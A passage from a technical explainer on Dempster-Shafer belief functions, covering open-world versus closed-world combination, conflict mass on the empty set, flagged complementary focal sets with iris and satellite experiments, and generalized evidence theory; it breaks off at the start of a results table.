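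The difference shows up when more information arrives. In another of Voorbraak's variants, the detective has already accounted for the alibi when he reads a reliable report that Big Boss used a second fair coin to choose between the men. If Peter now has probability 0 and Paul has 0.5, the detective can't add this report, because it requires the two men to have equal probabilities. Adding it to Halpern and Fagin's range doesn't work either, because Paul's probability would have to be 0 and Mary would be guilty for certain. The detective has to start again, give each man 0.25, and then account for the alibi, which gives the Bayesian result of 1/3 for Paul and 2/3 for Mary.

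Smets's model gives the same result once the detective knows about the second coin, but this makes its earlier answer of 0.5 for Paul look odd. Since α/(1 + α) never exceeds 1/2, anything the detective might learn about how Big Boss chooses between men can lower the belief in Paul but not raise it. The 0.5 is supposed to be the support for Paul that the evidence justifies, but it is the most that any fuller account of the evidence would allow.

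In *Practical Uses of Belief Functions* (1999), Smets lists the "Peter, Paul and Mary Saga" among toy examples that lead to no clear conclusion, because nobody can say definitively which solution is better.

### Mary's alibi

Peter's alibi caused no conflict, because Paul was still available to take over the mass that the two men had shared. Suppose instead that Mary has the alibi. The 0.5 on {Peter, Paul} stays where it is. The 0.5 on {Mary} has no remaining suspect to go to, so its intersection with {Peter, Paul} is empty. There are two ways to continue:

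| | Before the alibi | Closed world | Open world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass on {Peter, Paul} | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Mass on {Mary} | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Mass on the empty set | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Belief and plausibility of "Peter or Paul" | 0.5 to 0.5 | 1 to 1 | 0.5 to 0.5 |
| Belief and plausibility of Peter | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 |

In a closed world, the true hypothesis is in the frame. One of the three suspects killed Jones and it was not Mary, so it was Peter or Paul, and the coin must have come up for a man. Dempster's rule therefore removes the conflicting mass of 0.5 assigned to Mary and rescales the rest to sum to 1. In an open world, the true hypothesis may be missing from the frame. Clearing Mary then does not strengthen the case against the men, and her 0.5 stays on the empty set.

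The open-world calculation is Dempster's conditioning without the division. For any proposition A and new information B,

Bel(A given B) = Bel(A ∪ not B) − Bel(not B),

Pl(A given B) = Pl(A ∩ B),

m(∅ given B) = m(∅) + Bel(not B).

Here B is {Peter, Paul} and "not B" is {Mary}, so the belief in "Peter or Paul" is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The belief in the whole frame drops from 1 to 1 − m(∅), which is also 0.5. Smets takes B in these formulas to mean only that the killer is not Mary, which is what the alibi shows. Concluding that the killer is Peter or Paul also assumes that the list was complete.

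In Voorbraak's story, the list is complete, so the closed-world answer is correct. A belief of only 0.5 that a man did it would make no sense when the only woman is innocent. But suppose that the three names came from police files, and that Big Boss may employ people the police have never heard of. The coin then supported "a woman", and the detective wrote down {Mary} because she was the only woman on file. Her alibi shows nothing about how the coin landed, and rescaling would raise the belief that one of the men did it from 0.5 to 1 only because the files list no other woman.

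The open-world rule deals with only part of this problem. If the files may be incomplete, some men may be missing from them, as well as some women. Once Peter has an alibi, the 0.5 should therefore go to "Paul or some man not on file", but the rule gives all of it to Paul. It allows for unlisted men only once both listed men have alibis.

Wrongly closing the world is a danger outside detective stories too. El-Mahassni, in *A Protocol for Selecting a Rule of Combination*, gives the example of sensors that identify cyber attacks from a library of known types. If the library lacks the attack's type, reasoning that treats the library as complete may assign the attack to the wrong type.

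### Two arguments against rescaling

One reason not to rescale is that the list of suspects may be incomplete. In *The Nature of the unnormalized Beliefs encountered in the Transferable Belief Model* (1992), Smets gives two arguments against rescaling that are meant to hold even when the list is complete.

One argument against rescaling relies on Smets's definition of a proposition's plausibility as the greatest support it could come to have. Under this definition, new information should never increase plausibility. Before Mary's alibi, "Peter or Paul" had plausibility 0.5. Rescaling raises this to 1, while the open-world rule leaves it at 0.5.

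Smets concedes that one can question this argument, since it rests on a particular definition of plausibility. In ordinary probability, which is a special case of belief functions, plausibility equals probability, and conditioning often raises it. For example, the probability that a card is a heart rises from 1/4 to 1/3 when we learn that it is not a spade. Plausibility could equally be defined as the absence of evidence against a proposition. The only evidence against the two men was the 0.5 that pointed to Mary. If she is innocent and the list is complete, that evidence no longer counts against them. It would count against them only if it might have pointed to someone not on the list, so the argument needs the open-world assumption it was meant to avoid.

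The other argument concerns random mixtures. Suppose a random device selects one of two belief functions, the first with probability p and the second with probability 1 − p. Before we know the outcome, our belief is the weighted average of the two. Smets requires that conditioning this average give the same result as conditioning each belief function and then averaging with the same weights. He calls this the homomorphism requirement.

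Rescaling violates it. Suppose Big Boss had two plans and tossed a fair coin to choose between them. Under the first plan, the killer is Peter with probability 0.2 and Mary with probability 0.8. Under the second, it is Paul with probability 0.8 and Mary with probability 0.2. The average is 0.1 for Peter, 0.4 for Paul and 0.5 for Mary. After Mary's alibi, the results are:

| Method | Peter | Paul | Empty set |
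|---|---|---|---|
| Rescale under each plan, then average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Average, then rescale | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 |
| No rescaling, in either order | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

Smets proves that no other treatment of the conflict works. He lets x be the belief that the new information contradicts, and supposes that some amount g(x) goes back to the surviving hypotheses. The requirement forces g(x) = ax + b. Hypotheses that have been ruled out must end with belief 0 for every x, so a and b must both be zero. Smets then argues that the contradicted belief must go to the empty set, because on any other set it would add to the belief or plausibility of something.

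The proof is sound, but the requirement is hard to accept in a closed world. Mary's alibi is evidence about which plan Big Boss followed. She was unlikely to be innocent under the first plan and likely to be innocent under the second, so the plans' probabilities change from 0.5 each to 0.2 and 0.8. Averaging with these new weights gives 0.2 for Peter and 0.8 for Paul, the same result as rescaling the average. The first row of the table is wrong because it keeps the old weights. A Bayesian therefore has no reason to want the two orders to agree when the weights stay fixed.

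The arguments show that the open-world rule is consistent with Smets's view of belief as justified support, but not that someone with a complete list of suspects should use it.

### Contradiction or a missing suspect

Smets gives the mass on the empty set two meanings, one of which is contradiction in the evidence. If one fully trusted informant reports that the killer is a man and another, equally trusted, reports that it is a woman, all the mass goes to the empty set, and the evidence supports neither conclusion. Smets recommends that people reconsider their evidence more seriously as this mass grows, perhaps by discounting or dropping the least reliable source. He sees no sharp limit between acceptable and unacceptable conflict, and says that deciding how to reduce conflict requires information from outside the model.

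In this sense, unnormalized beliefs were a response to Zadeh. In his example of the patient with two doctors, the conflicting mass stays on the empty set, so the result doesn't look like a confident diagnosis. Smets says he gave up normalization after talking with Zadeh and Yager in Acapulco, which he dates to 1980 instead of 1982.

In the other meaning, the mass on the empty set is the belief that would have gone to hypotheses the person never thought of. People can list only the hypotheses they can conceive of at the time. Smets argues that when they make such a list, they implicitly condition on the truth being on it, perhaps mistakenly.

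In an example from Smets's 2000 survey, a witness with reliability 0.7 testifies that a killer is male, and the only male suspects are Phil and Tom. The set {Phil, Tom} gets mass 0.7 and the whole frame, which also contains women, gets 0.3. When Phil is cleared, the 0.7 moves to Tom. If Tom is cleared as well, the 0.7 moves to the empty set and the female suspects have the remaining 0.3. The witness may have been wrong, in which case the detective should look harder at the women, or the killer may be a man who is not on the list, in which case the detective should look for him. The masses don't favor either explanation. The case of the irises and the satellite image covers formal ways to separate them.

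In the 2000 survey, Smets mentions both meanings, sets the open world aside, and treats the mass on the empty set as conflict.

### Sherlock Holmes and the unforeseen

The economist Guido Fioretti prefers to keep the two meanings together. His *Sherlock Holmes Doesn't Play Dice* (2023) contrasts a gambler, who knows every way the dice can fall, with a detective, who must be ready for a solution nobody has yet imagined. Fioretti calls the detective's situation radical uncertainty and proposes measuring it by the amount of conflicting evidence. When clues contradict each other, the detective's picture of the case is probably wrong, and new possibilities may be about to enter the frame.

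Fioretti distinguishes suspended judgment about the listed suspects, represented by mass on the whole frame, from the fear that something else has happened, represented by mass on the empty set. Both masses have fallen to zero by the last chapter of a detective story. He also rejects an all-purpose hypothesis such as "everything else", which he considers an easy but illusory solution because it lets the detective set disturbing clues aside without explaining them.

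The published version, *Sherlock Holmes Doesn’t Play Dice* (2025), suggests that people start to invent new hypotheses once the mass on the empty set passes some threshold, which is much lower for Holmes than for Dr. Watson. It quotes Shafer's 1976 book, in a passage about how people choose a frame. A narrow frame lets pieces of evidence combine into interesting conclusions but also makes them contradict each other more, so widening it reduces both the conflict and the interesting conclusions. On this view, a large mass on the empty set is a reason to revise the frame, which Fioretti prefers to changing the combination rule to produce a compromise.

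This is sensible advice for detectives, but the calculation does not implement it. Under the conjunctive rule, the mass on the empty set can never fall, because the intersection of the empty set with any set is empty. To reduce that mass, the detective has to build a new frame and go through the evidence again. Suppose the police discover that Big Boss also employs a woman called Ruth. The coin's 0.5 for "a woman" now belongs on {Mary, Ruth}, and Mary's alibi moves it to {Ruth}, leaving nothing on the empty set. But this works only if the detective remembers that the 0.5 originally assigned to {Mary} meant "a woman", because the mass function doesn't record that.

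In *Evidence Theory*, Fioretti (2004) grants that the theory describes how people form beliefs once possibilities have appeared and is not meant to formalize how new ones emerge.

### When agreement produces conflict

Fioretti's proposal works only if conflict is a sign that something is missing from the frame. But the conjunctive rule also produces conflict between sources that agree, and several objections to the open world are based on this fact.

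In *Dempster-Shafer Belief Function*, Klopotek (2017) imagines two independent experts who both give a proposition A belief 0.7 and its negation 0.3. Combining their beliefs without rescaling gives A 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and its negation 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, which Klopotek rounds to 0.5 and 0.1. The remaining 0.42 goes to the empty set. He finds it "a dismaying property of a theory" that two experts who agree should lower his belief in what they both say, and he therefore considers only closed-world theories.

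He gives 0.7 and 0.3 for the closed world, as if the second expert had added nothing. Dempster's rule actually gives 0.49/0.58, or about 0.845, for A and 0.155 for its negation. The correct figures strengthen his objection, because independent agreement should increase confidence, and it does with rescaling.

A defender of the open world could correctly reply that A has still gained on its negation, since the ratio between them rose from 7:3 to 49:9. But comparing the two beliefs while ignoring the empty set amounts to rescaling them. The 0.42 can't stand for an unlisted possibility, because A and not A cover every possibility. It can only represent conflict, even though the two experts do not disagree.

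The problem gets worse with more reports. In *Pitfalls for recursive iteration in set based fusion*, Powell, Roberts and Marshall repeatedly combine the same weather forecast, 0.9 for snow and 0.1 for rain. In an open world, the belief in snow after n reports is 0.9ⁿ. After seven reports, more than half of the mass is on the empty set, although every report favored snow and put no mass on anything but snow and rain. Eventually the empty set holds nearly all of the mass, and new forecasts make almost no difference.

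Powell and colleagues find a different fault in the closed world. If each forecast gives snow only 0.55 and rain 0.45, Dempster's rule gives snow more than 99% after 23 reports. That confidence is justified if the reports are independent, but not if they repeat the same information, like the jaundice findings that were counted twice. The open-world result is wrong in both cases, because forecasters who all favor snow, even independent ones, give no reason to expect weather that nobody has thought of.

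*A Relationship of Conflicting Belief Masses to Open World Assumption* (Daniel, 2016) uses a die to argue against the open-world reading, which treats mass on the empty set as belief in an unforeseen outcome. Two people believe that a die is fair and give each face 1/6. Combining their beliefs with the conjunctive rule leaves 1/36 on each face and 5/6 on the empty set. If that 5/6 represented an unforeseen outcome, two people who agree completely would have to be fairly confident that the die will land on an edge or a corner. Daniel attributes the 5/6 to conflict inside each opinion, because each divides its belief among mutually exclusive outcomes. Treating it as belief in something new hides this conflict.

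The same problem arises when people deliberately allow for the unforeseen. In Daniel's example, both people assign 0.1 to the empty set and 0.15 to each of the six faces, so each considers a surprise less likely than any particular face. After combination, each face has 0.0225 and the empty set has 0.865, more than six times the faces' combined total.

Daniel also argues that the mass on the empty set can be read purely as belief in an unlisted hypothesis only if every focal set includes that hypothesis without naming it. The detective's {Mary} would mean "Mary or someone not on file", and {Peter, Paul} would mean "Peter, Paul or someone not on file". The detective could then correctly treat contradictory clues as evidence of a stranger, because a stranger would be the only possibility they share. But the belief that the killer is one of the three would be zero from the start, however strong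 the evidence against them. The same difficulty arose with Peter's alibi, where the rule gave Paul 0.5 outright although an unlisted man might have done it. The detective can't both have positive belief that Paul is the killer and treat all of the conflict as evidence of a stranger.

Two belief functions can also conflict even when their combination assigns no mass to the empty set. *On Hidden Conflicts of Belief Functions* (Daniel and Kratochvíl, 2019) studies such cases. Suppose one informant divides belief equally between {Peter, Paul} and {Peter, Mary}, and another is certain of {Paul, Mary}. The intersections are {Paul} and {Mary}, so the conflict mass is zero. Yet the second informant rules out Peter, whose guilt was compatible with everything the first said.

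Dempster's rule discards the mass on the empty set at every step. Keeping that mass through the calculation gives a useful rough warning, but the objections count against reading it as the probability that the culprit is not on the list.

### Placing a bet

Whatever the mass on the empty set means, it disappears when the detective moves from the credal level to the pignistic level to place a bet. Once the empty set can have mass, the formula for pignistic probabilities needs an extra divisor:

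BetP(ω) = the sum of m(A) / (|A| · (1 − m(∅))) over all A that contain ω.

After Mary's alibi, Peter gets half of the 0.5 on {Peter, Paul}, which is 0.25. Dividing this by 1 − 0.5 gives 0.5, and Paul gets the same. These are the closed-world odds. Even if the detective kept half of the belief away from the two men because the files might be incomplete, the detective would still pay 50 cents for a ticket that returns $1 if Peter is guilty. For Zadeh's patient, the same calculation again gives the tumor probability 1.

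Daniel points out that the open and closed worlds always lead to the same pignistic probabilities, because rescaling can wait until the end, as with the jaundice findings. A difference can arise only if the two camps use different methods to turn beliefs into probabilities. If all three suspects have alibis, the mass on the empty set is 1 and the formula gives no odds.

The divisor also causes trouble for Smets's argument for equal sharing, the one about the two friends and the drink. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) reports that he based its averaging requirement on the principle of maximizing expected utility. The requirement fails when two belief functions have different masses on the empty set, as they do in Big Boss's two plans. After Mary's alibi, the first plan leaves 0.2 on Peter and 0.8 on the empty set, so the betting probability of Peter is 1. The second leaves 0.8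 on Paul and 0.2 on the empty set, so the betting probability of Peter is 0. Averaging these probabilities gives 0.5. Averaging the beliefs first gives 0.1 for Peter and 0.4 for Paul, and the betting probability of Peter is then 0.2. Refusing to rescale made the two orders agree for beliefs, but they still disagree for betting probabilities.

If the detective leaves out the divisor and prices Peter and Paul at 25 cents each, the two prices add up to 50 cents. If the bet must end with one of the men guilty, an opponent can buy both tickets from the detective for 50 cents and be certain of collecting a dollar. The detective avoids this sure loss only if the bet can also end with neither man guilty, and then that outcome needs its own price. A detective who wants odds on a stranger therefore has to put the stranger on the list, as an extra element of the frame like the one for the unlearned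 seabed.

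## Irises and a satellite image: telling conflict from a missing hypothesis

After Mary's alibi, the detective had mass 0.5 on the empty set and could not tell whether to distrust the evidence or look for a stranger. In *Open World Dempster-Shafer Using Complementary Sets*, Skau, Armstrong and colleagues (2023) object to using the empty set for an open world mainly because of this ambiguity. They separate the two cases by changing what a focal set can be.

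### A flag on every focal set

Skau and colleagues attach a true-or-false flag to each set of hypotheses. With the flag "true", the set has its usual meaning, that the answer is one of its members. With the flag "false", it stands for everything outside the set, including hypotheses that nobody has listed. We can write these complementary focal sets as "in {Mary}" and "outside {Mary}". Three suspects have eight subsets, so there are sixteen complementary focal sets. Four of them need special attention:

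| Complementary focal set | Meaning |
|---|---|
| in ∅ | nothing is true (a contradiction) |
| outside {Peter, Paul, Mary} | none of the listed suspects |
| in {Peter, Paul, Mary} | one of the listed suspects |
| outside ∅ | anything at all |

In a closed world, the top two rows both represent the empty set, and the bottom two both represent the whole frame. So the usual vacuous mass function still assumes that the true answer is on the list, which means it does not represent complete ignorance.

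The conjunctive rule multiplies masses as before. Only the intersections are new:

in u and in v give in (u ∩ v),

in u and outside v give in (u without the members of v),

outside u and outside v give outside (u ∪ v).

A contradiction therefore needs at least one source that places the answer inside a set of listed hypotheses. Sources that only exclude hypotheses can together rule out the whole list, but the mass then goes to "none of the listed" and not to conflict.

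Suppose the police files may be incomplete. The half of the coin's mass that meant "a woman" can then be assigned to everyone outside {Peter, Paul}, and the half that meant "a man" to everyone outside {Mary}. Mary's alibi assigns mass 1 to everyone outside {Mary}. Combining it with the coin evidence gives 0.5 to a stranger, 0.5 to "Peter, Paul or a stranger", and nothing to the contradiction. Peter's alibi also gives a better result than before. The 0.5 that Smets's rule gave to Paul alone now goes to "Paul or a stranger".

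Daniel objected that if every focal set implicitly includes the stranger, no evidence can support the belief that one of the three did it. The flags avoid this because each mass has its own. If Paul left fingerprints, the mass from that evidence can be assigned to {Paul}, while the mass from the coin stays open.

The "outside" sets automatically include any hypothesis added to the list. If the police discover Ruth, the 0.5 on "none of the listed" becomes mass on {Ruth}, and the detective doesn't have to go through the evidence again. But outside {Mary} becomes {Peter, Paul, Ruth}, although that mass came from the coin landing for a man. A flag can't record that an unlisted suspect must be male, so the detective has to correct this set by hand.

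Skau and colleagues also prove that fixing the list before combining the sources gives the same masses as fixing it afterwards. Anyone who knew the full list from the start could therefore use ordinary mass functions. The flags are useful because they let one put off choosing the list.

A small example from the paper separates conflict from a missing hypothesis. Among other masses, one source assigns 0.1 to "in {A, B}" and 0.4 to "outside {A}", while the other assigns 0.3 to "in {C}" and 0.1 to "outside {B, C}". Combining "in {A, B}" with "in {C}" gives 0.03 to the contradiction, and combining the two "outside" sets gives 0.04 to "none of the listed". Smets's model would give only the total, 0.07. The belief in C is 0.31 if the list may be incomplete and 0.47 if it is complete. The difference is the 0.16 on "outside {A, B}", which supports C alone only if the list is complete.

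### Three species of iris

Skau and colleagues tested the method on a classic dataset of 150 irises, 50 each of the species Setosa, Versicolor and Virginica. Each flower has four measurements: the length and width of its petals and sepals. They trained a separate detector for each species on 30 flowers of that species alone and kept the other 20 for testing. A detector either accepts or rejects a flower. If the Versicolor detector accepts a flower, all the mass goes on "in {Versicolor}"; otherwise, it all goes on "outside {Versicolor}".

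With only the Versicolor and Virginica detectors, the 60 test flowers fell into these groups:

| Test flowers | Versicolor | Virginica | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Setosa | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| 20 Versicolor | 15 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 20 Virginica | 0 | 18 | 1 | 1 |

Smets's model would put the mass of all 26 flowers in the last two columns on the empty set. The flags separate the three flowers that both detectors accepted from the 23 that both rejected, and 20 of those 23 belong to the missing species. When the researchers added the Setosa detector, these 20 moved to {Setosa}, and none of the earlier masses needed recomputing.

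Three flowers remained under "none of the listed" even though the list was now complete. They were Versicolor and Virginica flowers that the detectors for their own species had rejected. Skau and colleagues acknowledge that mass on "none of the listed" can mean either that the frame is incomplete or that the detectors need improvement. So the method separates contradiction from rejection, but a rejected flower may still belong to a listed species.

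The result also depends on how much one trusts a rejection. According to a footnote in the paper, a rejection could count as no information, with its mass outside ∅, if the training and test flowers might come from different populations. The 20 Setosa flowers would then fall under "anything at all" and would no longer point to a missing species. If each rejection is instead reliable with probability 0.9, two rejections put 0.81 on "neither", 0.09 on excluding only the first species, 0.09 on excluding only the second, and 0.01 on "anything at all".

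Every mass in the experiment is 0 or 1, so a few lines of ordinary code that check whether two detectors both accept or both reject a flower would give the same table. The experiment shows how masses are combined, but masses between 0 and 1 need a different test.

### Anchorage from space

The satellite experiment does use graded masses. Skau and colleagues took an image of Anchorage, Alaska, from 2 August 2021, made by one of the European Space Agency's Sentinel-2 satellites, which record 13 bands of light. Different materials reflect these bands differently, so specialists compare two bands, X₁ and X₂, with an index called the normalized difference:

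ND = (X₁ − X₂) / (X₁ + X₂).

The researchers used a lower and an upper threshold to turn each index into masses. All the mass goes on "outside" below the lower threshold and on "in" above the upper one. Between them, the mass on "in" rises linearly from 0 to 1.

| Index | Bands compared | Supports | Thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water | green, near infrared | in {water} | 0.3 and 0.5 |
| Vegetation | near infrared, red | in {vegetation} | 0.2 and 0.5 |
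| Snow | green, shortwave infrared | in {water, snow} | −0.1 and 0.2 |

Imagine a pixel with a water index below 0.3, a vegetation index of 0.26 and a snow index of 0.11. The water index puts all its mass on outside {water}. The vegetation index puts 0.06/0.3 = 0.2 on in {vegetation} and 0.8 on outside {vegetation}. Together they leave 0.2 on vegetation and 0.8 on "neither water nor vegetation". The snow index puts 0.21/0.3 = 0.7 on in {water, snow} and 0.3 on outside {water, snow}. Adding it gives:

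| | in {water, snow} 0.7 | outside {water, snow} 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| **in {vegetation} 0.2** | contradiction 0.14 | in {vegetation} 0.06 |
| **outside {water, vegetation} 0.8** | in {snow} 0.56 | none of the listed 0.24 |

The snow index can't distinguish snow from water, but the water index has already excluded water, so 0.56 goes to snow alone. The three indices don't need a common frame.

In the real image, water and vegetation were easy to identify, but large areas had most of their mass on "neither". A comparison with the ordinary color picture suggested that snow was missing from the list. When the researchers added the snow index, the water and vegetation masses hardly changed, and the mass on "neither" split between snow and "none of the three". Skau and colleagues report in their conference poster that far fewer pixels were left unclassified, and that most of those remaining were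 urban areas or open rock. Very little mass went to the contradiction.

The masses showed where something was missing, but a person had to look at the picture to work out what it was. The researchers judged the result by eye rather than against a labeled map, so there is no accuracy figure. The method can reveal a missing class only if the existing detectors reject it. The snow index can also respond to clouds, so a cloud might count as snow and never reach "none of the listed".

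### Zadeh's example in an open world

The practitioner's guide of 2025 uses the flags to revisit Zadeh's example. Skau and colleagues ask two forecasters, Alice and Bob, what the weather will *not* be. The list contains rain, snow and hail. Alice is certain that it won't hail and fairly sure that it won't snow. Bob is certain that it won't rain and fairly sure that it won't snow. Their masses combine as follows:

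| | outside {rain, snow} 0.9 | outside {rain} 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| **outside {hail, snow} 0.9** | none of the listed 0.81 | none of the listed 0.09 |
| **outside {hail} 0.1** | none of the listed 0.09 | outside {rain, hail} 0.01 |

The total on "none of the listed" is 0.99, and there is no conflict. Snow, the only listed option that neither forecaster excluded completely, has plausibility 0.01, whereas Dempster's rule in a closed world would make it certain. Sleet, which nobody mentioned, has belief 0 and plausibility 1. Skau and colleagues work through the medical version in slides for their 2023 conference talk. With masses of 0.99 and 0.01, 0.9999 goes to a diagnosis that neither doctor considered.

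The answer changes because the forecasters now only exclude outcomes. Alice's mass of 0.9 on "outside {hail, snow}" is compatible with rain but doesn't support it, since it fits sleet equally well. Any positive evidence she had for rain is lost. Suppose she restores it by putting 0.9 on "in {rain}" and 0.1 on "in {snow}", while Bob still gives only exclusions. The conflict is then 0.99, and Dempster's rule again makes snow certain.

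Even when both forecasts give only exclusions, one of them may be wrong, which is a more natural explanation than sleet. For Zadeh's doctors, a reliability of 0.9 restored the two leading diagnoses because the contradiction reduced trust in both doctors. Here the same discounting still leaves 0.80 on "none of the listed" and gives rain and hail a plausibility of only 0.10 each. Exclusions never contradict each other, so the calculation doesn't reduce trust in either forecaster. The open-world version is right if the exclusions are sound, but otherwise it leads people to look for an unlisted kind of weather when the true one was on the list.

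Unlike the 2023 paper, the guide allows no mass on "nothing is true". It uses Dempster's rule to delete contradictions and rescale the remaining mass, but it keeps the mass on "none of the listed". Skau and colleagues see an advantage in not having to explain what it would mean to believe that nothing is true. But the user can't see how much the sources disagreed unless the program reports K separately.

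### Odds that depend on how the world is closed

Betting is harder with open sets because the pignistic rule divides each mass by the number of hypotheses in its set, and an "outside" set has no definite number of hypotheses. One solution in the guide is to close the world first by combining the mass function with one that puts mass 1 on a chosen list of hypotheses, which makes the odds depend on that list.

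In one of the guide's examples, a meteorologist assigns a mass of 0.4 to the weather being in {rain} and 0.6 to it being outside {snow}. If the list of possible weather types is rain, snow and hail, the 0.6 goes to {rain, hail}, and rain gets a pignistic probability of 0.7. If the list also includes sleet, the 0.6 goes to {rain, hail, sleet}, and rain's pignistic probability drops to 0.6. Skau and colleagues conclude that if the list is probably incomplete, "the pignistic may not be a stable quantity".

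This also affects their version of Zadeh's example. If Alice and Bob can bet only on rain, snow and hail, closing the world deletes the 0.99 and makes snow certain, which the open world was supposed to avoid. If sleet is also an option, it gets 0.995 and snow gets 0.005.

The other way is to use a formula for betting without closing the world. Skau and colleagues adopt it for the rest of the guide, but their worked table does not seem to follow it. The masses are 0.4 on in {rain}, 0.2 on in {rain, snow}, 0.3 on outside {snow} and 0.1 on outside ∅. The table gives rain 0.85 and snow 0.15, which are the betting probabilities after closing the world on rain and snow. If open sets have infinite size, as the guide assumes, rain gets 0.5, snow gets 0.1, and the remaining 0.4 goes to everything unlisted. This would give unlisted hypotheses some probability, but it would also give them all the mass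 of every open set, however well a listed hypothesis fits it.

### Letting each source report the unknown

Yong Deng kept the empty set and gave it a narrower meaning. His *Generalized evidence theory* (2015) starts from two causes of conflict, unreliable sensors and an incomplete frame. In his example, an air force's radars can recognize three types of enemy fighter, A, B and C, but the enemy has secretly built a fourth, D. When a D flies past, one radar reports A and another reports C. Medicine was in a similar position before SARS appeared, because its list of the causes of pneumonia was incomplete.

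In a 2014 draft, Deng asked why Smets's model waits until sources are combined before putting mass on the empty set. If the world is open, a single source should be able to do so from the start. In Deng's theory, the empty set stands for whatever is outside the frame, and two sources combine by the rule

m(∅) = m₁(∅) · m₂(∅),

m(A) = (1 − m(∅)) · m₁₂(A) / (1 − K) for every non-empty A,

where m₁₂(A) is the result of the conjunctive rule, and K is all the mass that this rule would send to the empty set. Conflict between listed hypotheses is rescaled away, so it doesn't normally count as evidence of something unlisted.

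Oddly, the rule can lower the mass on the empty set when two sources agree on it. In one of Deng's examples, the sources assign 0.6 and 0.7 to the empty set, which represents an unlisted target, yet the combined mass is only 0.42. Jiang and Zhan (2017), in *A modified combination rule in generalized evidence theory*, changed the rule so that agreement on the empty set no longer counts as conflict. The empty set then behaves like an ordinary hypothesis under Dempster's rule, and the same two sources give it 0.42/0.48, or 0.875.

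Neither rule solves the radar problem unless the radars themselves signal that something is odd by putting mass on the empty set. Suppose neither does, and one puts 0.9 on A and 0.1 on B while the other puts 0.9 on C and 0.1 on B. Deng's rule then reduces to Dempster's and makes B certain. If one radar instead puts everything on A and the other everything on C, K is 1 and the rule sends all the mass to the empty set. A small shared belief in B is therefore enough to change the conclusion from "certainly unlisted" to "certainly B". Deng considers the result for total conflict reasonable, because such conflict should make us suspect an incomplete frame. But one of the radars might just be broken, and the theory was meant to distinguish that case from a missing hypothesis.

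Deng's sets are also less expressive than flagged sets. A source can divide its mass between "A" and "something unlisted", but no set means "A or something unlisted", so the source can't assign mass to "anything at all" either.

### Removing one species at a time

The result therefore depends on how each source's mass on the empty set is calculated. Wu, Liu and Tang (2020), in *A new approach for generation of generalized basic probability assignment*, calculate it for the irises with triangles. For each species and each measurement, they draw a triangle that rises from 0 at the smallest value in the training flowers to 1 at the mean, then falls back to 0 at the largest value. A new flower's measurement crosses each triangle at some height. The part of the height that several species share goes to the set of those species, the rest goes to the species whose triangle is highest at that measurement,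 and any shortfall from 1 goes to the empty set.

For example, one Setosa flower has sepals 5.1 cm long, and this measurement puts a mass of 0.680 on Setosa, 0.061 on {Setosa, Versicolor}, 0.133 on all three species and 0.126 on the empty set. Its sepal width of 3.8 cm is unusually large even for Setosa and puts 0.487 on the empty set. So the mass on the empty set reflects distance from the average flower, whether or not the flower belongs to a new species. Petal length puts 0.920 on Setosa, and the modified rule combines all four measurements into 0.998 on Setosa and 0.002 on the empty set.

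Wu and colleagues then removed each species from the frame in turn. We can compare their results with those for the flagged sets, because the errors of the three separate detectors determine what any pair of them would have done:

| Missing species | Missing flowers recognized, flagged sets | Missing flowers recognized, triangles | Known flowers correct, flagged sets | Known flowers correct, triangles |
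|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setosa | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 33 of 40 | 35 of 40 |
| Versicolor | 17 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 39 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Virginica | 19 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 37 of 40 | 36 of 40 |

With the triangles, the method recognized all 60 flowers of a missing species, and its nine errors were all on known species. A likely reason is that a single measurement outside every triangle puts all its mass on the empty set, and the modified rule then ignores the other three measurements. This makes the method good at detecting unknown species but likely to misclassify unusual flowers of a known species.

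These differences are too small to favor either method. The training sets differed in size, and the description of the triangle test is inconsistent. It gives 40 training flowers for each species, which leaves ten for testing, but the results cover 20. Some test flowers may therefore have been in the training set.

Setosa is also unusually easy to tell from the other species, because petal length alone separates it. In Wu and colleagues' training data, the longest Setosa petal was 1.9 cm and the shortest petal of any other species was 3.0 cm. Versicolor and Virginica are harder to separate because their petal lengths overlap between 4.5 and 5.0 cm, and the flagged sets missed four flowers among them. Even if a method catches 20 out of 20 such flowers, its true miss rate could be as high as about 14% at the 95% confidence level. Data like these can show that a calculation puts mass where its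 designers intended, but not how often it would fail on a class that closely resembles a known one, or on inputs with thousands of measurements instead of four.

### Sources with different lists

When one source's list includes a hypothesis that another's lacks, the usual approach is to find a common refinement, a longer list that splits the hypotheses on both lists into finer ones. In *Fusion of evidential CNN classifiers for image classification* (2021), each mass then moves to the set of finer hypotheses that its old set covers, and Dempster's rule combines the results. If one source distinguishes water from land and another distinguishes frozen from unfrozen surfaces, the refinement has four members. But a refinement can only divide hypotheses that are already listed, so a list of Setosa and Versicolor can't be refined into one that includes Virginica.

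*FNBT* (He, Ma and colleagues, 2025) addresses this case with a method called full negation belief transformation. In its example, two companies can't share data. Company A trains a classifier on Setosa and Versicolor, and company B trains one on Versicolor and Virginica. Dempster's rule would treat a species' absence from either training set as a reason to exclude it. Only Versicolor is in both sets, so every flower would be classified as Versicolor.

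The method first checks whether one source has a focal set that overlaps none of the other's. If so, it merges the hypotheses in both sources' focal sets into one list. It then treats each mass as evidence against the source's other hypotheses. For example, classifier A's mass on Setosa becomes "not Versicolor", which on the merged list means {Setosa, Virginica}. The method then combines the new masses with Dempster's rule. In terms of flags, each source's support for a set becomes an "outside" set, and the merged list is treated as complete, which closes the world.

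In Zadeh's example of the two doctors, with masses of 0.9 and 0.1, the method moves the first doctor's 0.9 on meningitis and the second doctor's 0.9 on concussion to "not a tumor". Combining them gives 0.81 to {meningitis, concussion}, 0.09 to each alone and 0.01 to a tumor. He and colleagues regard the paradox as resolved, but both doctors had all three diagnoses on their lists. The method drops concussion from the first doctor's list because it has no mass, and so treats a diagnosis the doctor ruled out as one the doctor never considered. It would ignore even a brain scan that had excluded concussion.

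It makes more sense for classifiers that really have never seen a class. He and colleagues tested it on irises, wheat seeds and wines, each with three classes, by giving each of two training sets one class of its own and half of a shared class. The table shows the percentage of test samples that each method classified correctly:

| Method | Irises | Seeds | Wines |
|---|---|---|---|
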